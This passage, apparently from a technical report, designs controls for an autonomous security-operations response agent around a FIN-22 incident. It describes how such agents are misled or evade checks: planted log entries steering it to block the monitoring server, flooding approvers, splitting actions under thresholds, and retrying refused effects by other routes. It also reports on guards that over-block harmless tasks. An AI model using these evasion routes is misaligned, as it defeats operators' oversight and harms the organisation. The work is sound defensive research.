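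At least one company, Blackpoint Cyber, already sells automatic containment. *The Clock Is Ticking*, its July 2026 announcement, describes an agent that responds to attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts by suspending the account, forcing a password reset and disrupting active sessions. The agent also logs its reasoning. It acts alone only when its confidence passes a set threshold, and sends other cases to an analyst. The company says that before letting the agent act, it ran it alongside analysts until its recommendations consistently matched their decisions.

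In a press release the same day, Blackpoint Cyber (2026) reported an average time to containment of under two minutes and a fastest time of 21 seconds. Neither announcement gives the number of legitimate users the agent has locked out, which a customer would need to judge whether the speed is worth it. The training data came from "millions" of accounts according to one announcement and "nearly a million" according to the other.

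The Australian Signals Directorate is more cautious. Its July 2026 statement recommends approval points for higher-risk activities, a way to reverse the agent's actions, and more autonomy only as confidence grows. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a research survey, also found that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work.

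The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) allows more automation. It accepts autonomous actions that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, and suggests that AI could run several response playbooks at once at machine speed. But it recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Every block changes the state of a firewall, so a strict interpretation would limit the agent to read-only actions. The two recommendations are compatible if advance approval counts as human approval. In the FIN-22 design, the head of the SOC gives that approval by countersigning the role manifest.

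The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say in their joint guidance that the system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary. The agent should never make that decision, because an attacker who can plant text that makes it block the monitoring server could also make it classify the block as low-risk.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

In SENTINEL-RL, Vallabhaneni and colleagues sort actions into three tiers:

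| Tier | Examples | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Searching logs, querying security products | Nothing, but the system records the action |
| 2. Reversible containment | Quarantining an inbox | A second language model, called the critic, checks the reasoning |
| 3. High-stakes action | Disconnecting a machine, shutting down part of the network | An analyst approves |

The agent must also write a script to undo each action it proposes, and an analyst can run that script with one click. For a response agent with a closed action list, having programmers write the undo commands in advance would be safer, since a misled agent could also write a faulty script.

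An analyst can usually reconnect a machine in minutes, although the paper calls the third tier irreversible. Disconnecting a machine is serious because of its reach, meaning how many people and services it affects before anyone reverses it. Disconnecting the payroll server on payday could affect the whole company, even though it is easy to undo. Deleting one temporary file is permanent but may affect nobody. A SOC should judge reversibility and reach separately, and ask for approval when an action is hard enough to reverse or its reach is large enough.

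The paper is also inconsistent about the second tier. Elsewhere it requires an analyst to approve any configuration change, which would leave the system little to do automatically beyond reading.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no results for the tiers or the undo scripts, so their evaluation can't show whether the tiers work. The component they trained could choose only among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict. Its accuracy figures therefore measure how well it recognises attacks, not how well it chooses a containment action.

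The system can't reach a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources, a rule that would be useful in any design. For FIN-22, those sources should be on different machines, because the malware could write matching entries in two logs on the same machine.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, use estimated impact to decide which actions need a person. Their system first ranks the possible responses by

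score = α × containment − β × business impact,

where α and β are weights that the organisation chooses. In their worked example, an attacker has stolen a finance employee's login and is moving towards a database server. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the scores are:

| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the employee's account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
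| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

The system recommends isolating the workstation, which seems sensible. If the target were instead a server with the highest possible business impact, 1.0, isolation would still score 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.344, more than three times the score for monitoring. Based on the ranking alone, the system would recommend disconnecting the server. A separate rule protects the server by sending any plan above an impact threshold to an analyst.

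Plans that pass this rule start as a dry run, in which the system works through a response without changing anything. The system carries them out only when conditions meet its constraints. A SOC could leave a new agent in dry-run mode for a few months and compare its choices with those of analysts. This would expose many cases where the agent chose the wrong target, but it would not show how users cope when the agent disconnects a machine from the network.

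Roy and Singh tested their prototype only in dry runs, using 5,000 recorded login events and an invented network of 50 machines. In the example, the system ruled out a harmless misconfiguration because it found no service or task linked to the employee. If the company's records were out of date, the same check could rule out a correct innocent explanation.

The two designs also treat isolation differently. AgentSOC rates isolating a workstation as low impact, while SENTINEL-RL leaves disconnecting any machine to a person. A SOC has to decide this for its own network and record the decision. For each kind of action, the record should state how independently the agent may act, who answers for its mistakes, and when the permission expires. If nobody renews the permission, the action should require approval again.

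### Approving one exact action

Suppose the agent asks an analyst to approve "isolating the infected workstation". If the analyst's click approves only that description, compromised agent software could isolate the monitoring server instead. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval: an attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that runs. European rules for remote payments already work this way. The code a payer enters is valid for only one amount and one payee.

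The researchers built a gateway that meets both conditions. Adapted to the FIN-22 design, it would work like this:

1. The policy service signs an action manifest to isolate FIN-22 for one hour, using the machine's inventory identifier.
2. The gateway stores the manifest and computes its hash.
3. The gateway builds the approval screen from the stored manifest. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box, marked as untrusted.
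4. The analyst approves, and their phone signs the hash with a passkey, a private key that the agent cannot reach.
5. The gateway checks the analyst's signature and carries out the stored manifest once.

If the agent software substitutes MON-01, the hash changes and the analyst's signature no longer matches. The gateway must also record which approvals it has accepted, as it does with manifest serial numbers. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about a related design. If the analyst replies after the manifest has expired, the policy service should check the incident again and issue a new one.

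The phone signs the hash without showing what it stands for, so the analyst has to trust the screen. An intruder inside the gateway could display FIN-22 while requesting a signature for MON-01.

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and could measure how eight of them tied an approval to an action. In four of the eight, the action could change after approval.

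The source of the text on the approval screen also affected how many attacks approvers caught. In one test, an agent added a hidden recipient to an email and left this out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when shown the agent's description, but all refused it when shown a screen built from the actual command. Across the tests, the models caught 98% of attacks with the screen built from the command, up from 30% with the agent's description. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

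This suggests that an automatic check, like the critic in SENTINEL-RL's second tier, should read the exact command rather than the agent's account of it. The check would probably do less well on FIN-22, because a model can easily compare an email's recipients with a user's request, but an alert doesn't specify which machine the agent should isolate. In these experiments, signing on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, though it would still matter if an attacker took over that computer.

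A SOC can combine an exact approval with standing permissions. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a mandate, signed by a person, that lists what an agent may do, which actions need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires. Each request indicates whether the agent is relying on the mandate or on a person's approval of that specific action. If the agent is relying on a person's approval, the request must include that person's signature. The mandate resembles a role manifest, and the FIN-22 role manifest could include the same list of actions that need approval.

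An analyst may sometimes want to approve several actions together, because a separate request for each block would be too slow if the malware keeps changing addresses. Kodathala and colleagues allow a limited grant for this. The person approving it fixes every detail except those they explicitly leave open, and sets a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. For example, an analyst could approve up to five one-hour blocks on outside addresses that FIN-22 contacts in the next 30 minutes. The protected list would still apply to each block.

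### Hurried and habitual approval

Even an exact approval offers less protection when the analyst does not check the request carefully. If the agent sends 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the checks take nearly seven hours, so analysts will be tempted to skim. The 93% approval rate among users of Anthropic's coding agent is consistent with skimming, but it does not show how many requests they should have refused.

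In other kinds of work, people who use automated systems can overlook problems the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This effect, called automation bias, seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested it in pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples, and found participants relied more on AI advice under time pressure. But the AI's help also seemed to offset some of the harm time pressure did to their performance, and automation bias was not the main bias in the study.

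Evidence from SOCs is much thinner. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team built an AI assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports, and other experienced analysts used it during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, the analysts reused its output in their closing reports. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time on each ticket.

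Those analysts may have checked the output and found it sound. The researchers attribute the high rate to easy verification, and the assistant presented its evidence in the same form as a manual investigation, later with screenshots. But habitual acceptance would also produce a high rate, and the two are hard to tell apart in an observational study. The assistant's tools were read-only, so an analyst who carelessly accepted its advice could close a ticket wrongly but could not cut off a server by doing so.

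*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how a system's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate an alert. None of these studies measured how often analysts approve a wrong containment action, the figure a SOC would need for c in the formula.

One way to measure how carefully analysts review requests is to slip tests into the queue, such as a proposal to isolate a healthy server, and count how many they refuse. The gateway would have to recognise the tests and never carry them out. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a similar check, in which the system regularly sends a sample of cases to a person for review. The paper warns that handling more cases automatically when operators are busy could train them to approve without looking, but it has not shown that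 the samples would prevent this.

An attacker can also make the problem worse by leading the agent to send many requests. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding the approver succeeded 45–60% of the time even against their own gateway. The approver was simulated, so these rates do not describe real people. Their gateway merges duplicate requests, limits how many can wait at once, and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. For a response agent, a lockout should also alert a senior analyst. Otherwise, malware could trigger a lockout to stop the agent from asking for help.

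The best remedy is probably to ask for approval less often. If analysts see five requests a day instead of 200, they have time to check the target of each one. The approval screen can help by showing facts from the inventory, for example that 10.0.5.10 is MON-01 and that every workstation depends on it.

### Five actions in the FIN-22 incident

The table gives one reasonable way to sort five actions the agent might propose.

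| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search FIN-22's logs | Automatic, within the query limits | It changes nothing, although the results may include passwords |
| Block 203.0.113.7 for one hour | Automatic after fixed checks | It affects one outside address and ends by itself |
| Isolate FIN-22 | An analyst approves | It stops one employee's work, and the block has already made the delay less costly |
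| Disable the account of FIN-22's user | An analyst approves | It locks the employee out of every system, which could be what the attacker wants |
| Delete the malware file | The incident lead approves, after someone saves a copy | Nobody can undo it without a copy, and it destroys evidence |

Version 7 of the role manifest lets the agent request only blocks and isolations, so the SOC would have to issue a new version before the agent could request either of the last two. Until then, it can only recommend them.

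Blackpoint's agent suspends accounts automatically, and a SOC that sees many stolen logins might reasonably let its agent do the same to ordinary staff accounts. It should still require a person's approval before suspending an administrator's account, because it may need that administrator during the attack.

The table omits blocking the monitoring server because the agent should not be able to do this even with a person's approval. If an analyst needs to disconnect MON-01, they should do it from their own account, so that nobody can use the agent to persuade them to do it.

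The tiers also have to account for the combined effect of repeated actions. One automatic block affects little, but 50 could cut the company off from most of its suppliers. The attacks Kodathala and colleagues describe include splitting a large action into pieces that each stay under the approval threshold. The policy service should therefore require approval after, say, the third block in a session, and also count blocks across sessions.

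### When nobody can approve

If the agent asks to isolate FIN-22 at three in the morning, the approver may not answer. A second approver on call will usually solve this, but the SOC also needs a rule for when neither replies or the policy service is down.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises that agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It also recommends keeping some functions running when others fail. For FIN-22, the agent could keep searching logs while the gateway refuses new changes.

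When the policy service doesn't respond, refusing actions by default prevents unchecked mistakes, but it also lets an attacker who can overload the service prevent containment. Allowing them by default is worse, because the same attacker could remove every check that depends on the service. A compromise is to sign a small emergency permission in advance. For example, it could let the gateway isolate one ordinary finance workstation for one hour, once a night, if a request has gone unanswered for ten minutes. The gateway would hold the permission and a list of eligible machines, so it could act without the policy service. The permission has to be much narrower than the agent's normal powers, or an attacker would gain by causing an outage.

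Time limits create another problem during an outage. The block on 203.0.113.7 ends after an hour, and without the policy service nobody can sign a new manifest to renew it. The malware could then reach its operator again. The gateway could extend an existing block once, since this adds no new target, and alert an analyst before the extension runs out.

Analysts also need a way to act without the agent or the gateway. This is usually an emergency account with separate credentials, which the SOC keeps offline where the agent can never reach them. Using the account should require two people where possible and alert the head of the SOC, who should have the credentials replaced afterwards. Changes made this way appear in the firewall's log but not in the gateway's. An intruder's changes would look the same, so the analysts must keep their own record of each change they make.

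A SOC may also need to stop the agent. SENTINEL-RL includes a switch that returns the whole system to simple rule-based logging in under a minute. According to its *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, an Australian government standard calls for such switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. Automatically restoring that state could be dangerous for a response agent because it would lift the block on 203.0.113.7 along with any mistaken blocks. The switch should cancel the agent's tokens and leave its changes in place until an analyst reviews them.

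The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test how they would keep defending themselves if their AI tools failed or came under an attacker's control. To test this design, the SOC could switch off the policy service during an exercise and time how long an analyst takes to isolate FIN-22 by hand.

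## Which kinds of misuse do these controls stop, and which get through?

Most of the agent's actions will run without human approval, so the SOC relies on the token, the manifests, the closed action list and the log to contain the harmful ones. The table shows how each control affects the four routes to privilege misuse. "Limited" means that a control rules out part of the misuse or reduces the harm, and "only recorded" means that it helps the SOC only after the misuse has happened.

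| Route to misuse | Session token | Signed manifests | Closed action list | Tamper-evident log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through telemetry | Limited: the agent cannot turn a token for one target against another, but it can request a new token | Limited: they exclude protected targets and unlisted powers, but the policy service may sign for other wrong targets | Limited: planted text cannot add a command, but it can influence the choice of action | Only recorded: the entry leads an analyst to the planted text |
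| Mistake about the target | Unaffected: the token names whichever target the agent requested | Limited: the protected list excludes some wrong targets, and the time limit shortens a wrong block | Limited: the format check rejects a malformed target but accepts the wrong machine's address | Only recorded: the entry shows which change to undo |
| Exceeding the task | Limited: the use cap and expiry time slow the agent down | Limited: the agent cannot gain a power its role lacks, but it can overuse the ones it has | Limited: the agent cannot write its own commands, but it can repeat listed ones | Only recorded: the entries show how far the agent went |
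| Stolen credential | Prevented, if the thief lacks the agent's private key | Limited: a thief who also has the key can request only what a current manifest names | Limited: the thief can request only listed actions | Only recorded: the entry identifies the token to cancel |

Only one of the 16 pairs counts as prevention, and only conditionally. The controls work best against theft because a thief's request differs from a legitimate one in something the gateway can check, such as the key. When an attacker misleads the agent or the agent makes a mistake, the request still has the right key and format and a valid signature.

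### A valid order to block the wrong machine

Suppose the SOC has not yet put the monitoring server, MON-01, on its protected list. The malware on FIN-22 plants a log entry that falsely implicates MON-01's address, 10.0.5.10. The agent finds in the network records that FIN-22 does contact that address at regular intervals, and proposes a block. The token and signature are valid, the action is on the permitted list, the target appears in the evidence and the log is intact. The gateway carries out the block, and the SOC can no longer monitor the network.

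None of the controls has failed, because authorisation only compares a request with rules that people wrote earlier. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, states that its gateway "interprets no intent" and only compares a token with an act. The block is right only if 10.0.5.10 is attacking FIN-22, and no rule records whether it is.

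In one version of the incident, an intruder has taken over MON-01 and is using it to control FIN-22, so the block is correct. In another, MON-01 is healthy and the malware has planted the entry. If the request and the evidence are identical in both, any fixed rule gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. A stronger signature or a shorter-lived token would not help, because neither adds information about MON-01. The SOC needs evidence that the attacker does not control, such as an independent check of the programs running on the server.

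Koutidis and colleagues list this kind of attack among an attacker's expected goals and call it a "self-inflicted" denial of service. A diagram in their paper shows the check on arguments blocking it, but that check tests only the format of the address.

The problem is older than AI agents. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) describes attackers who forge the source address of their traffic so it seems to come from an innocent organisation. An administrator who filters the apparent source "unwittingly becomes an accomplice of the attacker" by cutting off legitimate users.

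People also make this mistake without an attacker's help. In February 2025 an operator at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was handling a report of a phishing site on R2, the company's file storage service. The operator disabled the gateway for the whole service instead of only the part of R2 that the report concerned, and every request to R2 failed for 59 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) attributed the outage to human error and weak safeguards in its tools. Its abuse-handling system could not recognise the company's own production accounts, so it allowed the action.

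Cloudflare's engineers took 28 minutes from the start of the outage to find the cause. They then tried to re-enable the gateway with an internal tool, but the tool relied on R2, so they had to bring in a team with lower-level access. Cloudflare also lost some customers' log data, up to 13.6% for deliveries to R2. Wrongly blocking a monitoring server could similarly disable the tools needed to detect or reverse the block. A SOC should therefore check that it can undo a block without relying on any machine the agent can block.

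### Better evidence, protected lists, caps and expiry

Comparing several kinds of evidence can expose some planted entries. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes measuring the disagreement, d, between a system's metrics, its logs and its traces, which follow requests from one component to the next. The evidence counts as consistent if

d(metrics, traces, logs) ≤ δ,

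where engineers set the threshold δ on clean data beforehand. If the planted entry stated that 10.0.5.10 had received 40 gigabytes from FIN-22, the network's traffic counts would contradict it. But the regular connections between the two machines are real. Every source would confirm them, and the check would pass even though the agent had misunderstood what they were for. The proposal itself includes the warning that correlated sensors can agree and still be wrong.

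A protected list can go out of date. If a technician moves the server to 10.0.5.11 and nobody updates the list, it still covers the old, empty address and leaves the server unprotected. After its outage, Cloudflare decided to change how it creates internal accounts so that their protection would not depend on staff remembering to label them. A SOC could similarly protect every internal machine by default and allow automatic action only on those its inventory classifies as ordinary workstations.

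Outside addresses are harder, because no inventory covers the internet. The SOC could require approval to block any address that, say, more than 50 of its computers contacted in the past month. That would probably have protected a widely used email service, but not a payroll provider that only three people in the finance department contact. Attackers can also hide behind popular cloud services, and the agent cannot remove an intruder from a protected server. Each entry added to the list therefore limits the agent's ability to respond automatically.

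A cap on the number of targets limits overreach, but it does not stop misuse that needs only one target, as with the monitoring server. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service run. Setting the number to zero shuts the service down in a single call, so the danger comes from the value rather than the command's name.

An expiry time limits how long a mistake lasts if the agent does not repeat it. When the block on MON-01 ends after an hour, the planted entry will still be in the logs, and an agent that reads it again may request a second block. The policy service should therefore send a renewal to an analyst if the evidence has not changed. Shorter blocks reduce the harm from a wrong target, but a correct block on 203.0.113.7 also ends sooner. Expiry works best for actions that leave no damage behind. Cloudflare's engineers had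 no direct control for turning the disabled service back on. Automatic reversal might have shortened the outage, but they also had to redeploy the service before customers could reconnect.

### Harm from a series of permitted actions

Suppose the company relies on two outside name servers, 198.51.100.53 and 198.51.100.54, to translate website names into addresses. Blocking one has almost no effect because computers switch to the other, but blocking both cuts staff off from most websites and email. The policy service checks each block separately, and each is harmless on its own. Two blocks are also below the limit above which the agent needs approval.

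One solution is to check the state an action would leave behind. A rule such as "at least one name server must remain reachable" would let the agent block either of two name servers, but not both. This needs no judgement from a model, but someone must have already recorded the dependency. For combinations of actions that nobody anticipated, researchers have tried keeping a running record of the agent's actions.

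*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that sits between a general AI agent and its tools. The guard's main rule is that text the agent reads may inform its reasoning but cannot authorise an action. Authority must come from the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent. If a document tells the agent to send a report to an outside "audit" address, the guard does not treat the document as permission.

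This rule is less protective for a response agent. By asking the agent to contain the threat on FIN-22, the SOC authorises it to block whatever address the evidence identifies. An attacker can therefore get the wrong address blocked by planting evidence that identifies it, without having to give the agent any new authority.

AIRGuard also keeps a ledger that records, for each action, the authority behind it, the trustworthiness of the source and target, the estimated risk, the guard's decision and the observed effect. The guard computes a cumulative risk from all the entries and becomes stricter when they match a dangerous pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. It can respond by asking the user, running the action in isolation or blocking it. AARM's session context serves much the same purpose, but Qin and colleagues built AIRGuard's ledger and tested it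 with live models.

The tests used two benchmarks. The table shows the results on DTAP-150, which contains 100 attacks and 50 harmless tasks in fields such as finance, law and telecoms. Another language model judged whether the agent had clearly refused or blocked legitimate work.

| Model | Successful attacks, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks clearly over-blocked with AIRGuard |
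|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% | 8% |

The guard stopped most of the attacks, but the agents also completed 11 to 18 percentage points fewer harmless tasks. The other benchmark, AgentTrap, has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in reusable skills and helper scripts, and 50 harmless tasks. Without AIRGuard, between 13.2% and 63.7% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model; with it, between 3.3% and 9.9% did. Completion of harmless tasks fell by at most four points, and the judge found clear over-blocking in 2–4% of them. How much such a guard disrupts harmless tasks evidently depends a lot on the work, so a SOC would have to measure this on its own incidents.

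When Qin and colleagues put AIRGuard's policy into GPT-5.4-mini's instructions without enforcing it, the attack success rate on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%, compared with 4% for the enforced version. This supports putting controls outside the model, but it does not show how much the ledger contributes, because the researchers never tested the guard with only the ledger removed. In the AgentTrap runs with the two GPT models, 17 attacks succeeded despite AIRGuard. In 11 of them, the guard did not classify the decisive action as dangerous, so keeping a record of earlier actions is not enough if the guard misclassifies the decisive one.

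An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying a different request that has the same effect. If the policy service rejects a request to block 10.0.5.10, the agent might ask to isolate MON-01 by name, which would cut off the same server. A service that checks each request separately would not detect that both requests target the same machine.

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a record of refused effects for the rest of the session. It reduces each request to a capability and a target, so a shell command and a tool call with the same result look alike. Fixed rules handle exact repeats. When a match is uncertain, a language model with read-only tools gathers more information, and the monitor makes the final decision. A response agent's policy service would also need an inventory that records 10.0.5.10 and MON-01 as the same machine in order to link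 them.

The researchers tested the memory by removing it from the full system on a sample of 60 cases. Successful attacks rose from 12.73% (7 of 55 usable results) to 19.30% (11 of 57). The memory may have helped, but chance could easily explain a difference of four attacks. Removing a separate step that reviews skills before their first use had a larger effect, raising the rate to 23.73%.

The full system blocked little legitimate work when nothing was malicious. Agents completed 98.7% of clean tasks with it and 100% without it. The review step, tested separately with two other models, wrongly blocked 3 of 53 clean packages (5.7%) with one model and 4 (7.5%) with the other. More legitimate work was lost when a task came with a malicious skill. The completion rate for legitimate tasks was then 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points lower than without protection, partly because the tests counted every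 request for a person's decision as a refusal.

These attacks were also fixed in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the monitor's rules could adapt to them. For example, in the benchmark configuration, the monitor stops counting a high-risk event after 300 seconds, and its strictest default frequency rule triggers at ten calls to one tool within five seconds. An agent that made one block every six minutes would avoid both limits and could make 80 blocks in an eight-hour night. For a response agent, the policy service should count all blocks still in force, regardless of when they began.

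Storing refusals could also help an attacker by causing the policy service to reject a valid block. If the service refused a request to block 203.0.113.7 because the evidence was incomplete, and the agent asked again with better evidence, the second request could look like an attempt to get around the refusal. The service should therefore store final refusals separately from requests that need more information, and let an analyst clear either.

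### When a control itself fails

An intruder who copies the policy service's private key can sign manifests for any target, and the gateway will accept the signatures. The usual defence is to keep the key where software cannot copy it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that holds each customer's signing keys in a key-management service, which never exports them. An intruder who controls the policy service can still request signatures from the key service. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) therefore puts fixed checks in front of the hardware that holds the key. The checks compare each request with a manifest the operator registered and limit the number of signatures in a session.

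If the SOC suspects that the key has been stolen, it has to replace it and make the gateway reject everything signed with the old one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* does this with numbered periods called epochs. Once the operator revokes a key's epoch, the gateway refuses all tokens issued under it. In the FIN-22 design, the same rule should cover manifests. Revoking an epoch cancels genuine authorisations along with forged ones, so the agent has to request its current ones again. It doesn't undo harm done before the theft was discovered, but that harm should be limited to wrong blocks, because the gateway checks the role manifest and the analyst's approval separately, with other keys.

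An intruder who compromised the token service could issue themselves a valid token by writing their own public key into it. The token would be of little use by itself, since the gateway also requires a manifest from the policy service. The intruder could take over a manifest that the agent had just obtained, but could use it only for the action the policy service had approved. The intruder could also stop issuing tokens, which would prevent the agent from acting and force the SOC to respond by hand.

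Shutting down the token service leaves its existing tokens valid until they expire. A compromised service could also have signed tokens in advance with later start times, such as one for every 15 minutes of the coming month. Short lifetimes don't protect against these, so the gateway also has to reject tokens signed with the service's old key.

The controls will also enforce a manifest that is too broad. Suppose an engineer changes the role manifest to let the agent block a range of addresses, because the malware keeps moving to neighbouring ones. The range 203.0.113.0/24 covers 256 addresses, but 203.0.0.0/8 covers about 16.8 million. If the manifest sets no maximum size and the head of the SOC countersigns it without noticing, the agent can cut the company off from millions of addresses with one permitted action.

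Before anyone signs a manifest, software could calculate the largest action the manifest allows and show that to the reviewer. The firewall could also refuse any range of more than 256 addresses from the gateway's account, whatever the manifest allows. This would apply a principle from *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work to one another, in which the gateway supplements the target system's own authorisation instead of replacing it. The agent could still make a mistake within that limit, such as blocking all 256 addresses when only one is hostile.

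Finally, an agent may be able to reach the firewall without using the gateway. Kodathala describes three defences, from weakest to strongest:

- A program scans the agent's configuration and reports any built-in tool, such as a shell, that duplicates what the gateway offers.
- The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host computer's files.
- Only the gateway holds the credentials, as in the FIN-22 design.

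With the last of these defences, a tool that avoids the gateway finds no credentials on the agent's machine. It may still find passwords in the logs, so a SOC should remove them before the agent reads the logs, and combine this defence with the restricted network. An administrator with a personal firewall account can still bypass the gateway, and the SOC would have to compare the two logs to find such a change.

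### The worst outcome of the FIN-22 incident

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to an agent. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something independent must make another decision.

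To apply these measures, suppose the company has 2,000 computers. Without the controls, the agent holds the vendors' permissions directly. With them, it works under role manifest version 7, which lets it automatically block only outside addresses and requires approval for every block after the third and for any isolation.

| Measure | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Every computer, ordinary account, address and log | The logs its role covers, and requests to block or isolate |
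| Maximum completed effect | 1,500 computers isolated within 15 minutes, and ordinary accounts disabled | Three outside addresses blocked for an hour each |
| Effective blast radius | Most of the company offline until staff reverse the changes | Up to three outside services unavailable for an hour, and up to 2,000 log records exposed |

The figure of 1,500 comes from Microsoft's limits of 100 isolation calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. If the SOC stopped the agent within the hour but took an average of four hours to reconnect each machine, the company would lose

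1,500 × 4 = 6,000 computer-hours.

With the controls, the worst case depends on which addresses the agent blocks. If it blocked an unprotected address that carried the company's email, all 2,000 computers would lose email for an hour, or 2,000 computer-hours. The harm would be much smaller than without the controls because the computers would otherwise keep working, but it would not be negligible. Protecting the email service would reduce this harm more than shortening the token's lifetime would.

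The role manifest allows 20 searches with up to 100 results each, which gives the total of 2,000 log records. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts a reply. Requiring approval before the reply is sent cannot undo the reading, and the data might still leak through another permitted route. The response agent likewise sends log records to its model without approval, so a complete assessment has to include those records.

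These figures cover one session. If the malware set off alerts on 20 machines, the agent could open 20 sessions and make 60 blocks. A company-wide limit would cap the number of automatic blocks in force at ten. The emergency rules for an outage would let the agent isolate one more workstation and keep each block in place for a second hour. The figures also assume that the gateway has not been compromised. An intruder inside it could still do everything in the middle column.

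Neither version includes the harm done when planted text causes the agent to close the alert. No limit on the agent's powers reduces that harm, so the SOC has to send some alerts to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, as Canale's fixed policy did.

### Would tight limits make the agent useless?

A fair objection is that these limits remove the reason for using an agent. Attackers change their methods, and last month's action list may not contain the right response to a new one. Suppose the malware on FIN-22 stops using 203.0.113.7 and instead passes its messages through a file-sharing service that the whole company uses. The best response may be to revoke one application's access to one employee's files. The agent's list doesn't include that action, and blocking the service would disrupt everyone. The agent was supposed to handle such cases better than a scripted playbook, but here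 it would fail in the same way.

Tight limits can also weaken security indirectly. OpenAI warns that people may turn to less governed alternatives when controls make legitimate work difficult. At the height of an attack, an engineer might give the agent an administrator role to get past a blocked action.

The usual reply is that the limits can be widened through a recorded request. OpenAI advises that an agent should pause and ask for a decision when a legitimate task outgrows its scope, and that organisations should prefer time-limited grants to permanent ones. Elastic least privilege automates part of this within fixed outer limits. In the file-sharing example, the agent's request would name the application, the employee, the duration and the evidence. The engineer and the head of the SOC could then sign a role manifest that expires after 30 minutes, and the log would record who approved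 it and why.

Text that an attacker can write must not be able to widen the agent's limits. ClawSentry accepts a wider scope only through channels reserved for its operator, and AIRGuard treats any authority that comes from a web page or a tool's output as invalid. These rules stop planted text from granting permission directly. But an attacker could still fake a convincing emergency so that the agent itself requests wider limits, and the people who sign would have to judge whether the evidence was genuine.

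Widening the limits also takes preparation, since the gateway cannot run an action it has no template for, even a signed one. The SOC could write and test some rarely needed actions in advance and leave them switched off. An analyst would have to do anything else by hand. Either way, the attack continues during the wait. If approval takes ten minutes and the malware reaches another machine every four, it will have spread to two more by the time the agent can act.

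The objection is stronger for repair than for containment. New attacks still have to use machines, accounts or network connections, so a short list of ways to cut these off will slow many of them. Repairs vary much more, but they can usually wait for a person. Under these limits, the agent can still investigate an unfamiliar attack and recommend a response that it isn't allowed to carry out. OpenAI similarly recommends limiting automated response to preapproved, well-bounded containment and keeping people in control of ambiguous incidents.

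The trials of response agents have not measured how often an agent fails to stop a new attack because it lacks a permission. They have shown the harm that too much freedom can cause, most clearly in the cyber range trial by Nyberg and colleagues. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to start with narrow limits and widen them when recorded requests show that analysts keep approving the same action.
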